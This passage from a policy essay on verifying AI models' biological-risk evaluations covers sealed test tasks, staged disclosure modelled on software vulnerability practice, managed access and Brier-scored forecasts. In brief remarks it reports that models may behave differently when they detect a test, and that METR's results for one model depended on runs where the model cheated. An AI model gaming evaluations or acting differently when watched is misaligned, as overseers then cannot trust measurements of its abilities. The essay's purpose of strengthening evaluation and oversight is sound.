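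Verifiers of AI models can also use random inspection. The invented verifier could seal each of its 200 tasks separately before testing, and a second reader could then pick 30 at random to examine. If 20 of the 200 were faulty, the sample would include at least one faulty task about 97% of the time. Because the verifier would not know which tasks the second reader would choose, it could not prepare good tasks for inspection and poor ones for the score.

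The rest of the comparison is weaker. The warhead protocol tests whether two objects are the same. The analogy therefore holds for checking that the model on sale is the one the verifier tested, though comparing hashes already does this better. It fails for judging whether the model is dangerous, because there is no reference model that everybody accepts as just above the threshold. With warheads, only the owner has something to hide, whereas in a biological evaluation the verifier's tasks may be as dangerous as anything the developer holds. A warhead also has the same shape whoever inspects it, while a model may answer one prompt and refuse the next, or behave differently when it detects a test.

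## Staged release, after the model of software vulnerability disclosure

A sealed record shows when a verifier wrote something down, but someone still has to decide when it is safe to open it. People who look for software flaws have long faced the same decision. Spreading knowledge of a flaw that lets criminals into a phone does harm, but the phone's owner has an interest in knowing about it. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker first and the public later.

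### From a private report to published details

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), covers how companies should receive reports of flaws and publish remedies. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates such cases, divides the disclosure process into phases.

1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator if necessary.
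2. The company acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
3. The company develops and tests a fix while everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. This period is the embargo.
4. The company releases the fix with an advisory that gives the affected products, the severity and the remedy.
5. Users install the fix.

The standard sets no deadline for any of this. In the edition that INCITS, an American standards committee, adopted in 2019, a disclosure timeline is an optional part of a company's policy, and the introduction rules out a single fixed process for every case.

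Some finders set their own deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives the maker 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero 2019). If the maker does so, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, though a company that commits to a fix within the following 14 days can get an extension. The deadline is only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

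Before Project Zero adopted deadlines, its researchers had spent over a decade letting companies choose when to disclose flaws. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule and published 95 of them without a fix, so companies had fixed 95.5% in time. It had also granted ten exceptions, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors from several manufacturers. These are Google's figures about its own policy, with no comparison group, but they are a large improvement on the researchers' earlier experience.

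### Announcing a report without describing the flaw

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has also told the public about each report within about a week of making it. The notice gives the recipient, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. Announcing the trial, Willis (2025) promised that, until the deadline, Project Zero would withhold technical details, attack code and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw.

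The notices are meant for companies further down the supply chain. A chip maker may fix a flaw months before the phone makers that use its chips pass the fix on, and a phone maker that knows a report exists can ask about it. The notices also let outsiders see which companies are late with fixes without learning what the flaws are. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 open reports and six more whose deadlines had passed without a fix. Five of those six concerned Google's own Pixel and Android products, and the oldest dated from March.

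The notices reveal more together than they do separately. Of the 44 open reports, 30 concerned the parts of Apple's software that handle images. An attacker who read the whole list would know where a skilled team had recently found many flaws. Willis argues that the mere existence of flaws is neither surprising nor alarming, which is reasonable for products widely known to have many. CERT/CC is warier, and cautions that disclosing a problem to the public without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until the remedy arrives.

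### A notice about an AI model

A verifier could publish the same kind of notice when it finds that a model's safeguards fail, but some fields would need to change.

| Project Zero's field | Equivalent for a model | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Company that received the report | Developer | Little, if most large developers appear on the list |
| Affected product | Left blank until the repair | Which model to try |
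| Date of the report | The same | Almost nothing |
| Date the 90 days end | Date of the next public statement | Nothing, if the interval never varies |
| None | Who else holds the full report | Almost nothing |

The product field causes the most trouble. Project Zero names the product to everyone and hides only the flaw. An attacker who reads "Apple, image software" still faces a search that may take weeks, but one who reads the name of a chatbot could start typing requests the same afternoon. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers would instead let trusted networks know that a model can be exploited, provided that the information does not reveal which model or by what method.

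The signature can also reveal the subject. If an organisation that tests only for biological risk signs the notice, readers know what kind of safeguard failed. A shared register that also covered privacy leaks, fraud and hacking would hide this, as long as the register's operator signed the notices and left out the finder's name until each case closed. Notices would also be more frequent, so each would attract less press attention than a single yearly notice about AI and biology.

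Suppose the invented verifier finds on 3 March that version 3's filter fails on some kinds of request. The register could print this:

> Finding 12 was reported to the developer on 3 March, and the developer acknowledged it on 6 March. The next public statement is due by 1 June. An independent second reader holds the full report.

A reader learns very little about the danger from this, but can tell on 2 June whether the promised statement appeared. After the repair, the register could also list the model's name, the repair date and how many days the repair took. SecureBio followed much the same order in handling the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, but gave no public notice at the start.

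### Repairs before publication in DNA screening

The closest biological precedent comes from companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous material. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found a weakness in the screening software and handled it much as a security team would. Their timeline shows how long each stage took.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The researchers take the finding to a workshop on AI safety |
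| From late 2023 | Ten months of confidential work on repairs with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers |
| December 2024 | A preprint describes the process, the results and recommendations |
| 2 October 2025 | The journal *Science* publishes the peer-reviewed paper, with sensitive data and code under restricted access |

At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised against distributing the paper, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), appeared about 14 months later, after companies had deployed repairs. Under Project Zero's rule, the details would have come out within 120 days.

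The researchers set no public deadline. They waited until the repairs were in place and widely adopted, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. This older kind of coordinated disclosure had disappointed Project Zero, but it worked here, probably because the companies wanted to cooperate and had a strong interest in fixing their own products. If one of them had refused, the researchers would have had to choose between publishing a weakness that had not been fixed and waiting indefinitely.

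Officials and biosecurity specialists also disagreed about what to release once the repairs were done. Some wanted everything published so that the work could be reproduced, while others wanted to limit what was published. The researchers settled on managed access, in which approved people can see sensitive material under agreed conditions. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, runs the system. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms.

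The researchers also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement in perpetuity, and the rules allow another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Under the same rules, IBBIS may release material when the risk subsides, though Microsoft's account gives no date. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

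A verifier could lodge its tasks and transcripts in the same way. Qualified strangers could then examine an attestation years later, whereas a second reader examines it once and the verifier may have helped choose that reader. The agreement would need an added term allowing every approved reader to publish a sentence stating whether the evidence supports the public summary, because a non-disclosure clause that silenced disagreement would defeat the purpose. Managed access also produces a record of who has seen what. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) similarly argues that restricting access to the tools themselves gives a foundation for overseeing how people use them.

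### What makes a deadline worth the risk

Project Zero defends deadlines partly on the grounds that attackers often find the same flaws independently, so a secret flaw is already dangerous. Suppose researchers report 1,000 flaws, and attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering each one. If companies take nine months to repair them, attackers will find about 166 flaws first. Suppose instead that a 90-day deadline gets 955 flaws repaired in three months, and the researchers publish the other 45 unrepaired. Attackers will find about 56 of the 955 before they are repaired, and if they also learn of all 45 published flaws, the total is about 101.

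The deadline is therefore better in this example, even if we pessimistically assume that misusers use everything the researchers publish. But its advantage disappears once more than about 11% of the flaws go unrepaired. The rates are invented, but the example shows how strongly the answer depends on whether someone can make a repair.

Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unrepaired flaws barely helps attackers, because a typical report covers one part of an attack, anyone able to complete the attack could usually find another flaw, and a fix tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. The first reason applies reasonably well to biology, where a single piece of information rarely removes every obstacle. The last does not, because no company can repair a fact about biology.

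Staged release is in some ways easier for the safeguards of a model that runs on the developer's own computers than for ordinary software. The developer can change a filter once and protect all its customers that day, so the 30 days for installing a fix are unnecessary. Project Zero publishes details soon after a fix partly because attackers can work them out from the patch, but here there is no published patch to study. A verifier could therefore report that a safeguard failed and was repaired but keep the method of getting past it private for longer, particularly if the method might work on other models.

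### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that has released a model's weights for download can correct the next version but not the copies people already have. The Frontier Model Forum's two conditions for sharing a vulnerability more widely are a repair or the passing of a set period, such as 12 months, and a downloadable model can meet only the second. At the invented rate of 2% a month, misusers would have found about 21% of such weaknesses by themselves after a year, and publication would reveal the rest to them.

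The set period is still useful if it triggers a review instead of a release. After a year, the model may be obsolete, or a newer public model may make the finding irrelevant. If the weakness remains useful to an attacker, the verifier can extend the secrecy for another year and give its reason. For these findings, the defenders who need the private report are often not the developer, so the verifier can help protect the public in the meantime by telling people who could reduce the danger by other means, such as health agencies or companies that screen DNA orders.

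Other developers may also need the withheld evidence, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat several, and models from different companies may acquire the same dangerous ability within months of one another. BSI's *Multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* adapts the ordinary stages of software vulnerability disclosure to cases with several vendors. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities, in which a coordinator would receive evidence from whoever found it and pass it to those able to respond. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that outside researchers who find flaws in AI systems should have standard report forms, legal protection and a shared channel for reaching every affected developer.

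Telling more organisations makes a leak more likely, as CERT/CC warns. If each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one, 18% with ten and 40% with 25. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, citing leaks and slower fixes. A coordinator can limit the damage from a leak by telling most recipients what to test or block, but not how the verifier found the problem. Even that may be too much to send to 25 companies if the problem is a dangerous ability rather than a failed safeguard.

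### Deadlines for answers and deadlines for details

A verifier that will never publish hazardous details can't use Project Zero's threat to publish after 90 days, so the developer has less reason to hurry. The verifier can threaten to disclose the delay instead. On day 90, it could tell the regulator that the problem remains, and the public register could list the entry as overdue, with the developer's name. People who want to misuse the model could then infer that a safeguard still has an unfixed fault. That risk seems acceptable for most faults, because these people already assume that safeguards are imperfect. For the few faults where it isn't, the regulator should get the report and the public entry should wait.

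A developer may also deny that a failure needs fixing. When a software company declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero stops treating the flaw as a security problem and publishes the details. A verifier should publish only the refusal and the developer's reason. Otherwise, a developer could call a failure intended behaviour and leave the verifier to choose between staying silent and publishing dangerous details.

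The verifier can promise a public answer by a fixed date for every kind of finding, but it can promise details for only some kinds.

| Finding | Details by a fixed date? | What should happen by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a published score or a wrong model version | Yes, within days | A correction with both figures |
| Information withheld for commercial reasons | Yes, when the agreed secrecy ends | Publication, or a new justification |
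| Harmless tasks withheld to avoid contamination | Yes, once the verifier retires them | Publication of the tasks |
| Failed safeguard on a model the developer hosts | General description after the repair; the method only if it no longer works elsewhere | Confirmation of the repair, or an overdue mark |
| Failed safeguard on a downloadable model | No | A private report to defenders and a dated review |
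| Dangerous ability | No | A verdict on the model, without the evidence |
| Hazardous biological facts in tasks or transcripts | No | A review, with managed access in the meantime |

A single finding can fall into more than one row. A hosted model's filter may fail because the model knows something dangerous, and repairing the filter leaves the knowledge in place. The verifier can then close the entry on the filter and open another for the evidence about the ability, with a yearly review. If nothing has changed when the review comes, the register still needs a new line:

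> We reviewed Finding 13 on 1 June and are still withholding the details because of the risk of misuse. The second reader agrees. Approved researchers can apply to see the details. The next review is due by 1 June next year.

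## Making attestations scorable and building a track record

A yearly review on a public register shows whether a verifier still stands by a decision to withhold something, but not how often its judgments turn out to be right. Weather forecasters can build a record of accuracy because anyone can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. A verifier can build a similar record only if it writes statements that can be checked against later evidence.

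### The parts of a scorable statement

The invented verifier's most careful claim about uplift was that its model raises novices' success on a stand-in task by less than 20 percentage points. It promised to withdraw the claim if a larger trial showed a gain "clearly above 20 points". That is much better than a vague phrase such as "no meaningful uplift", but nobody could score it, because the verifier didn't define "clearly", set an end date, name a judge or say what happens if the trial never takes place. A scorable version would fill in five entries.

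| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A trial of version 3 on the same task, with at least 400 people in each group, finds a gain whose whole 95% interval is above 20 points |
| Probability | 5% |
| Date | 1 June 2028 |
| Judge | A named university statistician, paid a fixed fee in advance |
| Unresolved cases | If nobody has finished such a trial by the date, the entry stays on the record as "untested" and does not affect the score |

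The verifier had earlier given an 85% chance that the true gain was below 20 points, which leaves 15% for a larger gain. The 5% is lower because the trial's estimate has to exceed 20 points by more than its margin of error, about six points. If the forecast event were not defined precisely, a reader might think the verifier had changed its mind.

The definition of the event also has to cover runs that are hard to score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs in which the model cheated. A forecast of that result could have been right or wrong depending on a choice METR made after seeing the runs. A verifier should therefore decide how to count cheating, refusals and crashes before it publishes a forecast.

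### Falsification conditions and predictions in model reports

In the falsification criterion of STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, developers must also state whether they registered those conditions beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's sample answer, an imaginary developer gives the British and American institutes a list of five findings before testing starts, any three of which would move the model into a higher risk tier. The findings include beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. A reader could check the published results against that rule without seeing the test tasks.

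None of the three 2025 model reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave concrete conditions of this kind. OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" in advance for its own use. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine several results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, which is hard to register in advance. They suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal much more risk than expected, and revise it if new information emerges. Such a list can be scored once someone attaches a probability to it, for example "We think there is a 15% chance that at least three of these five findings will appear".

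McCaslin and colleagues also ask for predictions, because people usually find ways to get more out of a model after its release and outsiders need time to prepare. The predictions should cover the next three to six months and, if anyone will be able to download the model, the next 12 to 24 months. Full credit requires a tentative estimate of when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. But developers can meet the criterion without giving any numbers. Even the sample answer, which expects users to get about 1.3 times the performance within three or four months, doesn't include a probability, so if users got 1.2 times the performance, nobody could tell whether the prediction had failed.

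Verifiers make unscorable forecasts too. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* advises policymakers to "expect this overall trend to continue", meaning that frontier models will keep improving at biological tasks. That is probably right, but no single result could contradict it. SecureBio could instead give a probability that some model will beat today's best score on one of its tests by at least five points before July 2027. Readers could then check the forecast against SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers nine companies and more than three years of scores.

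### Why years without an attack prove little

An attack is the event that matters most, but it is so rare that it is a poor test of anyone's judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

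A policymaker would care a great deal which figure was right, but it would be hard to learn that from experience. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would put the probability of the lower one at only 53% after ten years without an epidemic. It would take about 250 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure.

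An actual epidemic would not reveal much about verifiers' accuracy either. Investigators might never learn whether a chatbot had helped, and readers could infer little from one event about the dozens of models that verifiers had judged by then.

### Events that can stand in for an attack

Verifiers can make forecasts about events that are related to the danger and happen often enough to score.

| Substitute event | Likely wait | What it tests | Main weakness |
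|---|---|---|---|
| A retest with stronger elicitation | Months | Whether the verifier missed an ability | Better tools may have appeared since |
| A later uplift trial | A year or more | Whether the verifier judged correctly what people could do with the model | Nobody may run it |
| A second verifier's blind review | Weeks | Whether another competent team reaches the same verdict | Both teams may have the same blind spots |
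| The next model's score | Months | Whether the verifier understands the trend | A score is only loosely related to danger |

A verifier who predicts the result of a retest has to specify which methods count. "Another team using the methods available today will not get version 3 above the threshold" is a claim about the verifier's own skill. "Nobody will get version 3 above the threshold within a year, by any method" is more useful to the public but much riskier for the verifier. The invented model is six tasks below the threshold, so an honest verifier would probably give a retest far more than a 5% chance of crossing it.

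In a blind review, a second team gets the evidence but not the first verdict, and records its own verdict before comparing the two. A second reader, by contrast, already knows what the summary concludes. The verifier could forecast a 10% chance that the second team will disagree. Disagreement would show that the evidence allows more than one reading, but not which team is right.

Forecasts of the next model's score are the quickest to check, but the verifier must set the baseline in advance. For example, a forecast that OpenAI's next flagship would beat GPT-5.5 by at least ten points on World-Class Bio would have been right by the baseline SecureBio published in April, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a gain of about 15 points, but wrong by its summer report, which gives about nine. Such forecasts also lose their value as a test saturates, and Ho and Berg found that publicly described biology benchmarks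 saturate quickly.

A verifier can seal any of these forecasts if publishing it straight away would give away a result.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

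Suppose the verifier publishes ten attestations and gives each a 5% chance of being overturned by a substitute event, and one is overturned. Each of the nine that survive adds 0.05², or 0.0025, and the one that fails adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The total is 0.925 and the average is 0.0925.

A verifier gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If it thinks an attestation has a 20% chance of failing, its expected score is 0.16 when it writes 20% and 0.1825 when it writes 5% to sound reassuring.

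One failure in ten claims does not show that the verifier was overconfident. If it gives each claim a 5% chance of failing and is perfectly calibrated, it still has a 40% chance of at least one failure in any ten. The next table compares this verifier with one that also states 5% but whose claims fail 15% of the time.

| Failures in ten | Brier score | Chance if 5% really fail | Chance if 15% really fail |
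|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 60% | 20% |
| One | 0.0925 | 32% | 35% |
| Two or more | 0.1825 or higher | 9% | 46% |

The two verifiers are about equally likely to have a single failure in ten, so a score of 0.0925 barely helps a reader tell them apart. The good verifier is three times as likely to have a clean record of ten, but the bad one still gets it a fifth of the time.

After 50 attestations, readers can begin to tell the two verifiers apart. If they became suspicious after six failures, they would wrongly suspect the calibrated verifier about 4% of the time and correctly suspect the other about 78% of the time. A verifier that publishes ten attestations a year would need five years to reach 50, and most of the models it had judged would be obsolete by then.

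Pooling claims speeds this up. Ten attestations in a year, with five scorable claims each, would give 50 claims. But claims in the same attestation are not independent, since a team that prompted a model badly may get all five wrong. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 50 claims provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. Several verifiers could also pool their records, which would soon show whether claims given a 5% probability turn out true about 5% of the time across the field, but not which verifier is responsible if they don't.

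Publishing a score can also reveal how many claims failed. Anyone who knows that the verifier made ten claims at 5% can calculate from a score of 0.0925 that exactly one failed. The public should usually have this information. But if the failure revealed a dangerous ability that the developer had not yet dealt with, the verifier could wait and publish a score covering more claims.

### What happened to the biorisk forecasts

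The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study included some forecasts that could be checked. Most participants thought AI would not match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, shortly after the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the listed abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, gives the same 0.3% and 1.5% in its abstract, so the condition for the higher figure had been met before most readers saw it.

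In a later survey by the institute, the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3% again, not the 1.5% that readers might therefore have expected. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because the later survey had a different mix of experts and a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks causing a trillion dollars in damage. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "if this happens, I will believe that" as a commitment.

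In the later survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues also asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the 153-person laboratory trial run in the summer of 2025, before they could know the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| | Success with internet only | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
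| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much of the models, whereas the earlier group expected too little. The task may explain the difference, since one forecast was about a written test and the other was about laboratory work. A verifier should probably keep separate records for the two kinds of forecast, because a good record on one is weak evidence of skill on the other.

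The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues also ranked respondents by their combined results on 12 questions whose answers had become known. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Knowing a subject and knowing how likely one is to be wrong about it seem to be different skills, and an attestation needs both.

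The survey also indicates how much weight a substitute event should get. Respondents' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. A fivefold gain in the laboratory thus roughly doubled their estimate, so they saw the trial as relevant but far from decisive. They also forecast that 7% of novices with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts specify an event and a date, but nobody has promised to run the trials, so the forecasts also need a rule for what happens if the trials don't take place.

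### Grading judgments that rest on secrets

Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty as verifiers, since they share conclusions while hiding the evidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, showed that outsiders can still grade such conclusions. They studied 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011, each assigned a probability from 0/10 to 10/10. Two subject experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether each forecast event had happened.

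The analysts scored 0.074, which is better than the 0.240 they would have scored by giving the events' overall frequency every time. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence. When they wrote 75%, a figure nearer 90% would have fitted the results better.

The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, not in the finished versions that officials received. A verifier that is reluctant to print a probability could likewise record it privately for a judge to score later. It should at least write the number down itself, because when a report has only words, someone else has to guess what probability they imply. According to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, such guesses closely track the guesser's own opinion of the event.

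About 20% of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Mandel and Barnes left these out of their main result, then checked whether doing so had made the analysts look more accurate. When they coded each doubtful outcome as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the evidence, the score worsened only to 0.090. Some other forecasts had no number because words like "could" were too vague to translate. Treating those as 50% forecasts gave a score of 0.097.

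These results are encouraging, but attestations are harder to grade. The analysts forecast events such as wars and elections, whose outcomes anyone could see. When the outcome of an attestation depends on hidden material, the judge also needs access to that material and can publish only the outcome. The two Canadian judges agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both assessed. That is respectable, but if verifiers expect only 5% of their claims to fail, disagreement on 10% of cases could easily obscure the actual failure rate. Events for attestations therefore have to be defined much more precisely than those the analysts forecast.

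### Gaming the record

A verifier can improve its score without improving its judgment by adding claims that are almost certain to hold. Suppose it makes ten difficult claims, gives each a 5% chance of failing, and four fail. Its score on those is 0.3625, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. If it then adds 90 easy claims, gives each a 1% chance of failing, and none fail, its overall score drops to 0.036, which looks excellent.

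Verifiers who choose their own questions can score well by picking easy ones, so someone else should set some of them. A register could put the same ten questions to every verifier and publish their scores on those separately, next to the score of a simple rule such as "the same result as last year". When Mandel and Barnes had intelligence analysts' forecasts sorted by difficulty, the analysts did somewhat worse on the harder ones but still well. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and found no support for the idea that analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

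Choosing which models to judge is harder to detect. SecureBio publishes its own report "where public disclosure is appropriate" and plans to keep publishing reports on pre-release tests when this is necessary and helpful for transparency. This policy is sensible for a body that handles hazardous material, but it would let a less scrupulous verifier say nothing about the models it was least sure of. The developer may make the choice instead. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

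A register can discourage this by opening an entry when testing starts and scoring a missing verdict as 50%, the way Mandel and Barnes treated forecasts without numbers. Each blank would carry a penalty of 0.25. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of at most 0.25, and usually much less, so verifiers would not improve their scores on average by staying silent. If the developer blocked publication, the register could list the blank under the developer's name and leave it out of the verifier's score.

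Quietly revising a published statement is the easiest trick, because a web page can change overnight. Such revisions aren't always dishonest. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5.6 system card that figures for earlier models came from recent versions of those models and "may vary slightly" from those in previous cards. A general warning like this doesn't show which figures changed or by how much. Those details belong in the card's change log.

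SecureBio has committed to issuing errata to its reports and keeping a time-stamped changelog for its principles and practices page. The errata rule is unusually good because it covers changes of opinion as well as mistakes. But the changelog covers only that page, and an erratum is easy to miss if it appears months after the report and in a different place. SecureBio could extend the changelog to every report, showing the old and new wording side by side.

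Verifiers may hesitate to publish corrections if each one looks like a failure. Scoring each month's forecast separately solves much of this problem. Suppose a verifier gives an attestation a 5% chance of failing within a year, and it fails at the end of the year. If the verifier raised its figure to 90% only for the last month, its average squared error over the twelve months would be 0.83. If it had published the correction after the first month, the average would be 0.08. Scoring only the final figure would give 0.01 in both cases, and the verifier would have no reason to correct itself early.
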